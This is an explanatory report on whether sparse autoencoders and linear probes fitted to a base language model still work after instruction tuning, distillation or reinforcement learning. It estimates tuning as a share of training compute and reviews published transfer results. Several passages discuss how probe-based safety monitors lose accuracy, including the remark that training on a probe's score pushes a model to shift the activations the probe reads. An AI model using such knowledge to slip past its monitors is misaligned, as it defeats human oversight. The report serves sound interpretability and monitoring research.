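# How much tuning a model can take before sparse autoencoders and probes stop working, and whether their cost can be spread over model versions

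## Sparse autoencoders, probes and what counts as failure

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes on them layer by layer. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to learn what the model represents, and two of their standard tools are sparse autoencoders and probes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the numbers as a few active entries from a large dictionary, and many of the dictionary's entries match concepts people can name. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one chosen property from the same numbers, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Researchers fit both tools to one version of a model, but developers keep training their models, which changes the numbers the tools were fitted to.

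Suppose a developer has just finished pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. She fits an SAE to one layer of this base model, labels the features and trains a probe to detect cyberattack requests. Her colleagues then tune the model to follow instructions, refuse some of them and reason through hard problems. Customers will use the tuned model, so she has to decide whether to trust the old tools on it, refit them or start again. Her answer depends on the kind of tuning, on tuning's share of total training compute, and on what she counts as failure. It also depends on whether the probe's score was part of the training objective, because that would push the model to change the activations the probe reads. No one seems to have published the share of compute at which such tools stop working.

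Many people already use frozen tools, meaning tools that nobody has refitted after the model changed. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) releases SAEs for seven Qwen models but covers six of them only in their base versions, so anyone who applies the SAEs for those six to a chat version is using a frozen tool.

### From activations to features

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which carry one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is an activation, written $x$ below. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries.

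The single entries are hard to interpret because individual neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of thing (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). This is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept becomes a direction that mixes many neurons (Shu, Wu et al., 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions from activations alone, without a list of concepts to look for.

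The TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to GPT-4, has an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ and multiplies by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ that has one row for each dictionary entry, which gives every entry a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the surviving entries (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), each weighted by its score, and puts the offset back. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the copy,

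$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2,$$

with an auxiliary term to stop entries from falling permanently silent. For Qwen3-8B the released dictionaries have 65,536 entries per layer and let 50 or 100 of them fire on each token.

Other SAEs differ mainly in the sparsity rule. Older ones add a penalty on the size of $z$ to the loss, which shrinks the scores as a side effect. Google's SAEs for the Gemma 3 models (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*) give each entry of $z$ its own learned threshold.

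This procedure doesn't name the dictionary's entries. A language model usually does that afterwards, by reading passages on which an entry fires and writing a short description. McDougall and colleagues test such a description by giving it to a model along with a shuffled list of passages and asking which ones make the entry fire. A good description can be useful. For example, entry 6159 in one Qwen3 dictionary fires on Chinese, and *Qwen-Scope* suppressed it to stop a model from slipping into Chinese halfway through an English answer.

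### The linear probe

With a probe, the researcher picks the concept first and collects labelled examples of it. A linear probe on an activation $x$ estimates the probability that the property $y$ is present:

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $w$ is a direction in activation space and $b$ an offset. Fitting the probe means choosing both to minimise the average of $-\,[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$ over the examples. Using the probe as an alarm also requires choosing a threshold above which it flags an input.

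An SAE needs far more training data than a probe. A probe on Qwen3-8B has 4,097 parameters and is trained directly on labels for its target, so with ordinary regularisation a few hundred labelled examples are often enough. An SAE on the same layer has about 537 million weights and no labels. If 50 of its 65,536 entries fire on each token, the average entry fires once in about 1,300 tokens, and entries for rare concepts fire far less often. An entry gets a training signal from the reconstruction loss only when it fires. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) puts typical budgets at 250 million to 5 billion tokens, and Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for a GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million entries. Losing an SAE is worse than losing a probe mainly because training a new one takes so much more data.

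### Why both tools belong to one model

Both tools are fixed sets of directions that are meaningful only in the activation space of the model they came from. Suppose tuning changes the activation on some input from $x$ to $x + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is called drift. The probe's score before the sigmoid changes by $w^\top\Delta$. The score of each SAE entry changes by the product of its encoder row with $\Delta$, which can change which entries are in the top $k$. The decoder can still use only the old directions to reconstruct the activation.

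The effect of tuning on a probe depends largely on whether $\Delta$ varies between inputs. If tuning adds the same vector to every activation, all the probe's scores shift by the same amount. Their order doesn't change, so moving the threshold repairs the probe. If tuning rotates the direction along which the model stores the concept, the old $w$ picks up 87% of the signal after a rotation of 30 degrees, half after 60 and none after 90.

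A frozen sparse autoencoder or probe might still work on a tuned model because tuning starts from the base model's weights. The tuned model inherits the base model's directions for concepts, and how far they move depends on the training. There is no reason to expect two models trained from separate random starts to represent a concept in the same direction.

### Kinds of tuning

Tuning here means any training after pretraining. Four terms recur in the experiments.

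- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, with the same next-token objective as pretraining but on a much smaller and more selective set of texts. Instruction tuning is the common case.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way of doing the training, whatever the objective. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. A small correction in that sense can still move activations a long way.
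- Distillation trains the model on the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one, or on that model's full probabilities for each next token.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers, scores them with a grader or a learned reward model, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. There is no reference text to copy.

### Measuring the damage

For SAEs the most direct measure is unexplained variance,

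$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Zero is a perfect copy, and 1 is no better than answering with the mean every time. The figure can go above 1.

Explained variance can also be misleading, as Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of the models they studied, a single direction carried 70–99.9% of the variance, mostly because of a few tokens with enormous activations. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score however poorly it reconstructs the rest. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If tuning doubled that 33%, the total explained would fall only from 99.96% to about 99.93%, and a developer tracking that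 total would not notice the problem.

Measurement conventions can also mislead in the opposite direction, making an SAE appear to fail on a model that hasn't been tuned. *Qwen-Scope* left extreme activations out of training. When Delisle and Tan tested one of its SAEs on every token, the unexplained variance was 1.02, but it fell to 0.24 when they dropped the most extreme 0.8% of activations. A comparison before and after tuning therefore needs the same token filter for both measurements, and ideally a second figure that excludes the dominant direction.

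Cross-entropy loss recovered measures whether the copy is good enough for the model to use. Cross-entropy is the model's next-token prediction error. The tester replaces the activation with the SAE's copy, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the resulting loss with two reference points:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

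$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the intact model, and $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that 1 means the loss matches the intact model's, 0 means it is no better than with zeroing, and negative values mean it is worse.

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a uniform shift in activations does not change it, even if the deployed threshold has become useless. AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would deploy. A monitor on a million conversations a day produces about 10,000 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 1%, and few teams could review more. They need to know the probe's recall at that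 rate, which is the share of positives it catches when it may flag only 1% of negatives.

A small fall in AUC can mean a large fall in recall at a low false-positive rate. If the scores for positive and negative examples follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.99 means 83% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, while 0.95 means 50%. In this example, a four-point fall in AUC raises the share of positives missed from about one in six to one in two. The result also depends on whether the tester keeps the original threshold or resets it on the tuned model, which already counts as a small repair.

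### Three ways to fail

The simplest failure is that the SAE reconstructs activations less accurately. Tuning has changed the model's activations in ways that the old dictionary's directions can't represent well, so more of the variance goes unexplained. A developer can detect this without labels by running the same text through both models and comparing the SAE's reconstruction error. The remedy is to train the SAE further on the new activations.

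A label can also stop fitting while reconstruction holds up. An entry that used to fire on descriptions of violence, for example, may now fire on any request the tuned model is about to refuse, while the decoder's directions still span the space well enough to reconstruct activations. Fidelity scores don't detect this change. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, treats the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging them even on an unchanged model. Probes have the same weakness because they detect correlations, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems. If a probe for deception relies on a tone of voice that went with deception in the base model, tuning that changes the tone but not the deception will break the probe. Finding such failures takes new passages to test the labels and new labelled data to test the probe.

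One shortcut is to train a new SAE on the tuned model and count how many old features reappear. This count needs a baseline, because many features can fail to reappear even without tuning. When Delisle and Tan trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with different random seeds, only about 44–68% of the features in one had a close match in the other.

Finally, tuning might lead the model to stop computing a property at the layer being read, or to store it in a form no linear tool can pick up. Refitting would then waste money. Fitting a new probe to the tuned model with plenty of labels tests for this. If the new probe works where the frozen one failed, the information survived and only its direction or offset moved. If the new probe also fails, the property is not linearly readable at that layer, though it may still be present in another layer or in a non-linear form.

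### How good the tools are before any tuning

SAEs lose a good deal of information even on the model they were trained on. When Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the language-modelling loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on the loss-recovered scale.

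Both numbers are right. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction recovers most of the difference in loss, which is why Gao and colleagues prefer the compute comparison. That comparison makes small errors look large, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows and a modest rise in loss therefore corresponds to a large cut in compute. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, roughly what early scaling studies found, a tenfold cut in compute raises loss by only 12%. The 10% figure therefore does not mean that the SAE misses nine tenths of GPT-4's concepts.

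Later SAEs are hard to place on this scale because their makers mostly use other measures. McDougall and colleagues, for example, rely on the raw increase in loss and on unexplained variance. Delisle and Tan ran several public releases on the same Wikipedia text, with these results across layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings:

| SAE release and model | Unexplained variance | Outside the dominant direction |
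|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Gemma-2-2B and 9B) | 12–29% | 13–39% |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Gemma-3-1B) | 5–26% | 11–36% |
| Llama Scope (Llama-3.1-8B) | 32–42% | 32–44% |
| Qwen-Scope (Qwen3-8B, extreme activations removed) | 21–33% | 21–34% |

The spread within a row comes largely from choices such as layer and the number of active entries, so the table is a poor guide to which release is best. It does show that published SAEs normally leave a fifth or a third of the variance unexplained on the models they were trained on.

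A little extra training can remove some of the loss. Karvonen trained SAEs in the usual way and then, for the last 25 million tokens, added a term that penalises changes in the model's predictions. This closed 20–50% of the gap in cross-entropy. A similar gain on the GPT-4 dictionary would raise its compute equivalent from 10% to 15–30%, assuming the same 0.05 exponent. This estimate extrapolates from two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The effect on tests of how well features match concepts was mixed.

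Gao and colleagues' 10% figure for GPT-4 comes from measuring how much one SAE worsens the predictions of an unchanged model. It is not a tuning fraction, which is the compute spent on tuning divided by all the compute spent on training a model. A developer who spends 10% of her compute on tuning therefore can't use the figure to infer whether her tools will keep working. The fair baseline for a frozen SAE on a tuned model is its own score on the base model, which was never close to perfect.

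## Measuring tuning as a fraction of training compute

To compare her tuning run with a published experiment, a developer needs a common scale. The simplest is the tuning fraction:

$$f = \frac{C_{\text{tune}}}{C_{\text{pre}} + C_{\text{tune}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{pre}}$ is the compute used for pretraining and $C_{\text{tune}}$ is the compute used for all later training. Developers often divide by pretraining compute alone, which gives a larger number. Tuning that uses 10% as much compute as pretraining has a tuning fraction of 9.1%, and tuning that uses as much compute as pretraining has a fraction of 50%.

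The formula should count only training that shaped the final weights. Discarded runs leave nothing in the released weights, so they can't disturb a frozen SAE. Most research compute doesn't go into final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model, reports running each post-training stage several times to find good learning rates.

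### Counting operations

For each token, a transformer multiplies nearly every parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or $2N$ for a model with $N$ parameters. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes another $4N$ operations, half to carry the error signal back through the layers and half to compute a gradient for each weight. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ operations.

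In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and $N$ counts only the parameters used per token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ using a more detailed formula and converts that to about 2.5 million GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.8 million, which is close enough for a quantity that people mostly quote to the nearest power of ten.

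Reinforcement learning has an extra cost because the model must write its own training text. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or $2N$, and training on it takes the usual $6N$. The total is $8N$ per sampled token if the model generates each sample once and trains on it once. Real runs vary around that figure:

- A second training pass over the same samples raises the cost to $14N$.
- A penalty for leaving the starting model requires running that model on the samples too, which adds $2N$.
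- A sample that the developer throws away before training costs only $2N$.

A reward model or a language model acting as grader adds its own forward passes.

### A worked example

DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and used its outputs to fine-tune several smaller models, including Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-14B. Researchers have since tried probes on these distilled models, and the results are in the section on probes below.

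Pretraining and distillation both cost $6N$ per token here, on the same model, so $N$ cancels and the tuning fraction is a ratio of token counts. With round numbers, 800,000 samples of 5,000 tokens make 4 billion tokens. Two passes make 8 billion, against 18 trillion in pretraining, so $f$ is about 0.04%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) allow a closer calculation:

| Input | Value | Basis |
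|---|---|---|
| Samples | 804,745 | Reported |
| Average length | 5,355 tokens | Reported; Qwen's tokeniser may split the same text a little differently |
| Passes over the data | 2 to 3 | Reported as a range for the distilled models |
| Pretraining tokens | 18 trillion | Reported for the Qwen2.5 series; assumed for the 14B model |
| Cost per token | $6N$ in both stages | Assumed; ignores the part of attention that grows with text length |

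One pass is 4.31 billion tokens. Two passes give a tuning fraction of 0.048%, and three give 0.072%. To reach 10% by the same method, DeepSeek would have needed to train on 2 trillion tokens, about 230 times as many as in two passes.

The calculation leaves out the compute R1 used to write the samples. At $2N$ per token with 37 billion active parameters, writing the samples that DeepSeek kept took about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, nearly half as many as training the student, but it did not change the student's weights. The $8N$ rule does include generation, which makes up a quarter of it and doesn't change any weights either. But generation is part of the compute a reinforcement learning run uses, and developers include it when they report a total.

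### Why GPU-hours give a larger fraction

Developers pay for GPU time and usually report that. For reinforcement learning, GPU time gives a larger tuning fraction than a count of operations does, because the model has to generate text. In pretraining, the model processes all the tokens of a text together, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it fetches from memory. In generation, the model produces tokens one at a time, so the chip has to fetch the weights again at every step and is idle much of the time while they load.

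Denain and Wu assume that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning reach 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and that reinforcement learning reaches 5–20%. In their appendix the range for reinforcement learning is lower still, at 1–10%. If tuning takes a share $h$ of the GPU-hours, and the two stages run at utilisations $u_{\text{tune}}$ and $u_{\text{pre}}$, its share of operations is

$$f = \frac{h\,u_{\text{tune}}}{h\,u_{\text{tune}} + (1-h)\,u_{\text{pre}}}$$

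A developer who spends half her GPU-hours on reinforcement learning spends about 30% of her operations on it, or 12% if the appendix is right. These estimates use the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

Runs in which a model uses tools can reach an even smaller share of the chips' peak speed, because the chips may also sit idle while the tools run. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B. Its reinforcement learning stage took 1,536 GPU-hours to produce and train on 12,800 samples. Even if every sample had run to 131,072 tokens, the limit in the fine-tuning stage, H100-class chips would have run at a few per cent of their peak.

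### What developers have disclosed

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that spending on reinforcement learning was "small for all players" (quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise). DeepSeek's figures from the month before fit that description. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours, extending the length of text it could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

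Later disclosures give much higher figures. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, but doesn't give a share. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's total training at 246 million GPU-hours but warned that xAI's public statements are often vague. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget above 10% of the cost of pretraining. The largest figures come from Cursor, a coding-software company that builds its Composer models on other developers' base models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (early 2026) reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model did. Cursor's *Composer* page gives a share of 85% for Composer 2.5, released in May.

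| Date | Model | Tuning fraction | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.18% | GPU-hours |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | About 50%, if "pretraining scale" means equal | Not stated |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Above 9% | "Cost" |
| Early 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Above 50% | "Compute" |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | 85% | "Compute" |

The disclosed figures for 2025 and 2026 range from just over 9% to 85%. The R1 distillation, at about 0.05%, is less than a hundredth of the lowest of these. None of the figures comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Cursor is also unusual because it tunes for one kind of work.

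The line between pretraining and tuning isn't always clear. Before its post-training, DeepSeek-V3.2 went through continued pretraining on 943.7 billion tokens, about 6% of the number in DeepSeek-V3's original run, to adapt it to a new attention mechanism. DeepSeek counts this as pretraining, but anyone using an SAE trained on the earlier base model would have to count it as tuning. Cursor's 85% also includes continued pretraining.

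The DeepSeek-V3.2 figure may also overstate how much training the released model received. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each with large-scale reinforcement learning. It then trained the final model on their outputs, followed by another round of reinforcement learning. If the budget includes the specialists, as seems likely, part of it trained models that DeepSeek never released.

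### Why equal compute can mean unequal drift

Compute measures how much arithmetic a training run took, not how the run changed the weights. DeepSeek-V3.2's continued pretraining began with a stage of 2.1 billion tokens that could not have changed the activations in the residual stream, because DeepSeek froze the rest of the model and trained only a new component for selecting tokens, whose selections the model was not yet using. By contrast, the 8.6 billion tokens of the R1 distillation turned a base model into one that works through problems at length.

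With Adam, the usual optimiser, each training step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. *Glasseek*'s reinforcement learning ran for 100 steps at a rate of $10^{-6}$, so if it used Adam, no weight moved by much more than $10^{-4}$. Its supervised fine-tuning, at a peak rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, could have covered that distance in about five steps. Yet reinforcement learning took more than six times as many GPU-hours (1,536 against 240), so the stage that used less compute probably changed the weights more. Small changes can still add up, though, if thousands of weights push an activation in the same direction.

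Learning rates differ similarly between two ways of tuning the Qwen2.5 models. Alibaba fine-tuned the chat versions on over a million examples for two passes, starting at a learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-6}$. DeepSeek distilled R1 into the 14B model at $7 \times 10^{-5}$, ten times higher. The two runs could have the same tuning fraction and still change the model by very different amounts.

Many reinforcement learning runs also hold the model back on purpose. The training objective is then the reward minus a penalty,

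$$\text{reward} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

in which the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the starting point. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to it. DeepSeek varied the penalty by subject when training V3.2 and found that in mathematics a weak one, or none, could work better. So even within one run, some kinds of text may have drifted much further than others. The penalty applies only to output probabilities, which leaves activations free to move in any way that has little effect on the next token.

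How much a model changes also depends on how varied the tuning data is. About 92% of the tokens in the R1 distillation set are mathematics or code. Gradients from such similar texts tend to point in similar directions, so their effects accumulate instead of cancelling. If Alibaba had instead continued pretraining for the same number of tokens, with the original mix of text and the low learning rate that usually ends pretraining, the model should have changed far less. SAE users may also care about features that are active on text very different from the tuning data, such as medical conversations. How far those features move depends on how much of the model's internal computation is shared between the two kinds of text.

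LoRA, which learns a small correction to each weight matrix, weakens the link further. The frozen weights need no gradients, so training takes about $4N$ FLOPs per token instead of $6N$, almost regardless of the rank. But the rank limits the number of directions in which each correction can change an activation, so two runs with the same tuning fraction can have very different limits, such as 8 directions per matrix at rank 8 and 256 at rank 256.

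### Information per unit of compute

Reinforcement learning should arguably change a model much less than its compute suggests. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main premise of this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ord wasn't writing about SAEs or probes, but the premise is relevant to them.

Ord compares how much a model can learn from each token it processes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, the next token carries at most about 16 bits of information. Some tokens are much more common than others, which lowers the figure to about 11 bits. A model well into pretraining can already predict much of this from context, which leaves about 3 bits per token by Ord's estimate.

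In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning the model writes a long answer and then receives a single mark, right or wrong. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the mark carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90%. Spread over an answer of 10,000 tokens, one bit makes 0.0001 bits per token. Over a task of a million tokens it makes a millionth of a bit. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning offers between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

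For the 14B model above, reinforcement learning with a tuning fraction of 10% would allow about 1.5 trillion sampled tokens, or 150 million answers of 10,000 tokens each. Those answers could supply at most 150 million bits. The R1 distillation had a tuning fraction of about 0.05%, but its 4.3 billion distinct tokens would supply about 2 billion bits, assuming half a bit per token. That assumed figure is low because a model can predict much of a worked solution. If drift increased with the information supplied, a frozen SAE could keep working through far more reinforcement learning than distillation, measured by compute.

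Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what the model could learn, which training may not reach, and that a grader can award partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Ord also notes that bits differ in value. Whether an answer was right nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever does. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning has worked so well with so little information because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches broadly. If so, drift from reinforcement learning might be large on the trained tasks and small elsewhere.

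Some developers have found ways to supply more information. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes adding feedback at particular points in a long task. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a hint listing the available tools and records the model's token probabilities with the hint in place. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. A set of probabilities at the point of the mistake carries far more information than a pass or fail at the end, so Ord's ceiling of one bit per task does not apply to this part of the training.

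For frozen tools, the more serious objection is that the amount of information in the rewards doesn't determine how far the weights drift. A single bit decides whether an update makes an answer more or less likely, but the answer's thousands of tokens determine which weights the update changes. Random rewards would contain no information about the task, yet they would still move the weights. Training can also use compute without moving the weights. In the method DeepSeek uses, each answer's score is its reward minus the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. When every answer in the group is right, all the scores are zero and, apart from any penalty term, the compute spent on the group changes nothing.

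An observation by Epoch AI gives some indirect support for expecting modest drift. In a reply to Ord that is mostly about the cost of running models, Epoch notes that scaling up reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more reasoning steps into a single forward pass. The gains come largely from writing out more steps. SAEs and probes read activations inside forward passes, so the part of the model they read may change less. This explanation is a guess, and the tests of SAEs after reinforcement learning are better evidence.

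### Measuring drift directly

Someone who has both versions of a model doesn't need compute as a stand-in for drift. The easiest alternative to calculate is the relative distance between the two sets of weights,

$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert \theta_{\text{base}} \rVert}.$$

The size of the weight change can be calculated without any text, and calculating it layer by layer shows which layers tuning changed most. But it treats all weights alike, whether or not they affect the layer that the sparse autoencoder or probe reads. In DeepSeek-V3.2's first stage, for example, the new component's weights changed while the residual stream stayed exactly the same. A small weight change that consistently pushes activations along a probe's direction is a bigger problem for the probe, because it can ruin its scores.

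Activation cosine is closer to what the tools use. The developer runs the same text through both models and calculates, for each token,

$$\cos(x, x') = \frac{x \cdot x'}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the activations before and after tuning. A value of 1 means they point the same way. Because cosine ignores length, it would miss a change that doubled every activation, although such a change would make many more entries fire in an SAE with fixed thresholds. It is also open to the problem that Delisle and Tan found with explained variance. If one dominant direction holds 99% of an activation's squared length and stays put, tuning could replace everything else with something unrelated and the cosine would still be 0.99. Subtracting the mean activation and removing the dominant direction first gives a more honest figure.

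The third option is the divergence between the two models' outputs, averaged over tokens:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{tuned}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The penalty in reinforcement learning restrains this divergence, so some developers already log a version of it. But it measures behaviour, and the activations that an SAE reads in a middle layer may have changed little. For example, tuning that makes a model open with a refusal instead of an answer can produce a very large divergence on one token through changes in the last few layers. Conversely, a change in a middle layer that later layers cancel out would break the SAE without affecting the output.

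All the measures that use text depend on which text the developer chooses. A model tuned on mathematics may look almost unchanged on news articles. For a probe that detects cyberattack requests, the relevant sample is such requests and the ordinary traffic around them. The most useful number on that sample is $w^\top \Delta$, the shift in the probe's score, compared with the gap between its average scores for positive and negative examples. For an SAE, the most useful number is the change in unexplained variance.

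Compute has one advantage over these measures, in that developers know it before the run begins. They can use it to budget for refitting, and outsiders can estimate it for models whose weights they will never see. Knowing the fraction of training compute at which tools break would therefore be useful, but there seem to be no published estimates or forecasts of it for SAEs or probes. To estimate it, researchers would have to save a series of checkpoints during a long tuning run, test the same frozen tools on each, and repeat this with other learning rates and other kinds of tuning. Comparing one model before and after tuning gives only a bound. If the tool still works at the end, it can survive at least that fraction of that kind of tuning, and if it has failed, it broke somewhere earlier in the run.

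## Sparse autoencoders after supervised fine-tuning and instruction tuning

A frozen SAE usually keeps reconstructing activations fairly well after a developer turns a base model into a chat model, though some model pairs are clear exceptions. Researchers have done much less testing of whether the features still match their labels, which good reconstruction does not guarantee.

### The first test

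In 2024 a team of researchers trained SAEs on three pairs of base and chat models: Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-0.5B and the first version of Google's Gemma 2B. They used residual stream activations from a middle layer, computed on the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text. They then tested each SAE on the other model in its pair.

Using the base model's SAE on the chat model made little difference for Mistral and Qwen. Mistral's chat model predicted text almost as well with the base SAE's reconstructions of its activations as with those from an SAE trained on the chat model, although the base SAE needed more active features per token. As with GPT-4, an SAE can add noticeable loss and still score well on loss recovered, because zeroing the activations raised the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37.

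The test text also suited the base SAE, because it came from the Pile and not from conversations. When the team switched to about 50 instructions and the chat model's answers to them, both SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than on the Pile, but the base SAE's accuracy was still close to the chat SAE's.

### Very large activations and the Gemma exception

These good scores exclude the fewer than 1% of activations in each model whose norms (lengths) are far above the rest. The team removed them because the swapped SAEs reconstructed them so badly. They occur mostly on the marker that opens a text and on newlines. Tuning changed where they occurred. In Qwen's base model, all of them were on the opening marker, but in the chat model, 71% were on other tokens among the first ten. In Mistral, the share on newlines rose from 26% to 46%.

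Errors on these few tokens spread because later tokens attend to them heavily. Most of the size of these tokens' activations lies along a single direction. When Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's component along that direction with the average, Qwen2.5-7B's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. To avoid such errors, they remove the direction from the SAE's input and add the original component back to its output. This should preserve the large activations in a tuned model, as long as tuning hasn't rotated the direction.

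The SAE for the base Gemma model did not transfer to the chat model even without the large activations, probably because the weights of the two versions were unusually far apart. SAEs for the later Gemma 2 models do transfer reasonably well.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues (2024) tried published base SAEs on two models with more specialised tuning: MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a version of Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics, and a version of Gemma 2B tuned to write Python.

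| Measure | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between old and new activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Loss added by the SAE, before and after tuning | 0.15, then 0.16 | 0.51, then 4.21 |
| Unexplained variance, before and after tuning | 0.32, then 0.42 | 0.03, then 11.27 |
| Average correlation of a feature's firing before and after | 0.958 | 0.39 |

On Gemma, the frozen SAE reconstructed activations eleven times worse than a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. This is weak evidence about the effect of Python training, because the model was fine-tuned from Google's chat version, on which base SAEs already failed. Kutsyk and colleagues found that about a tenth of the Gemma features they sampled still fired in nearly the same places as before, with correlations above 0.8, but they warn that this could be noise.

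In the Mistral column, unexplained variance rose by ten points while the added loss hardly changed, so whether the SAE looks worse after tuning depends on the measure. Both columns also use text similar to the SAEs' training data, where drift is probably smaller than on the mathematics or code the models learned.

### Separating new text from a new model

When a developer moves an SAE to a chat model, the model's weights change and its input changes from web pages to conversations. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Feature Drift*.

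They trained base SAEs on 2 billion tokens of web text for six models, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each SAE had 65,536 features, of which 100 fired per token, and read a layer at about 35%, 55% or 75% of the model's depth. They then measured unexplained variance for the base model on web text and on conversations, and for the chat model on conversations.

Switching from web text to conversations added about 5 percentage points to the damage, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3. So roughly two thirds of the damage would have appeared without any tuning. A developer who compares the base model on web text with the chat model on conversations will attribute all 7 or 8 points to tuning, unless she also runs the base model on the conversations. She could probably avoid some of the damage by including conversations in the SAE's training text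 from the start.

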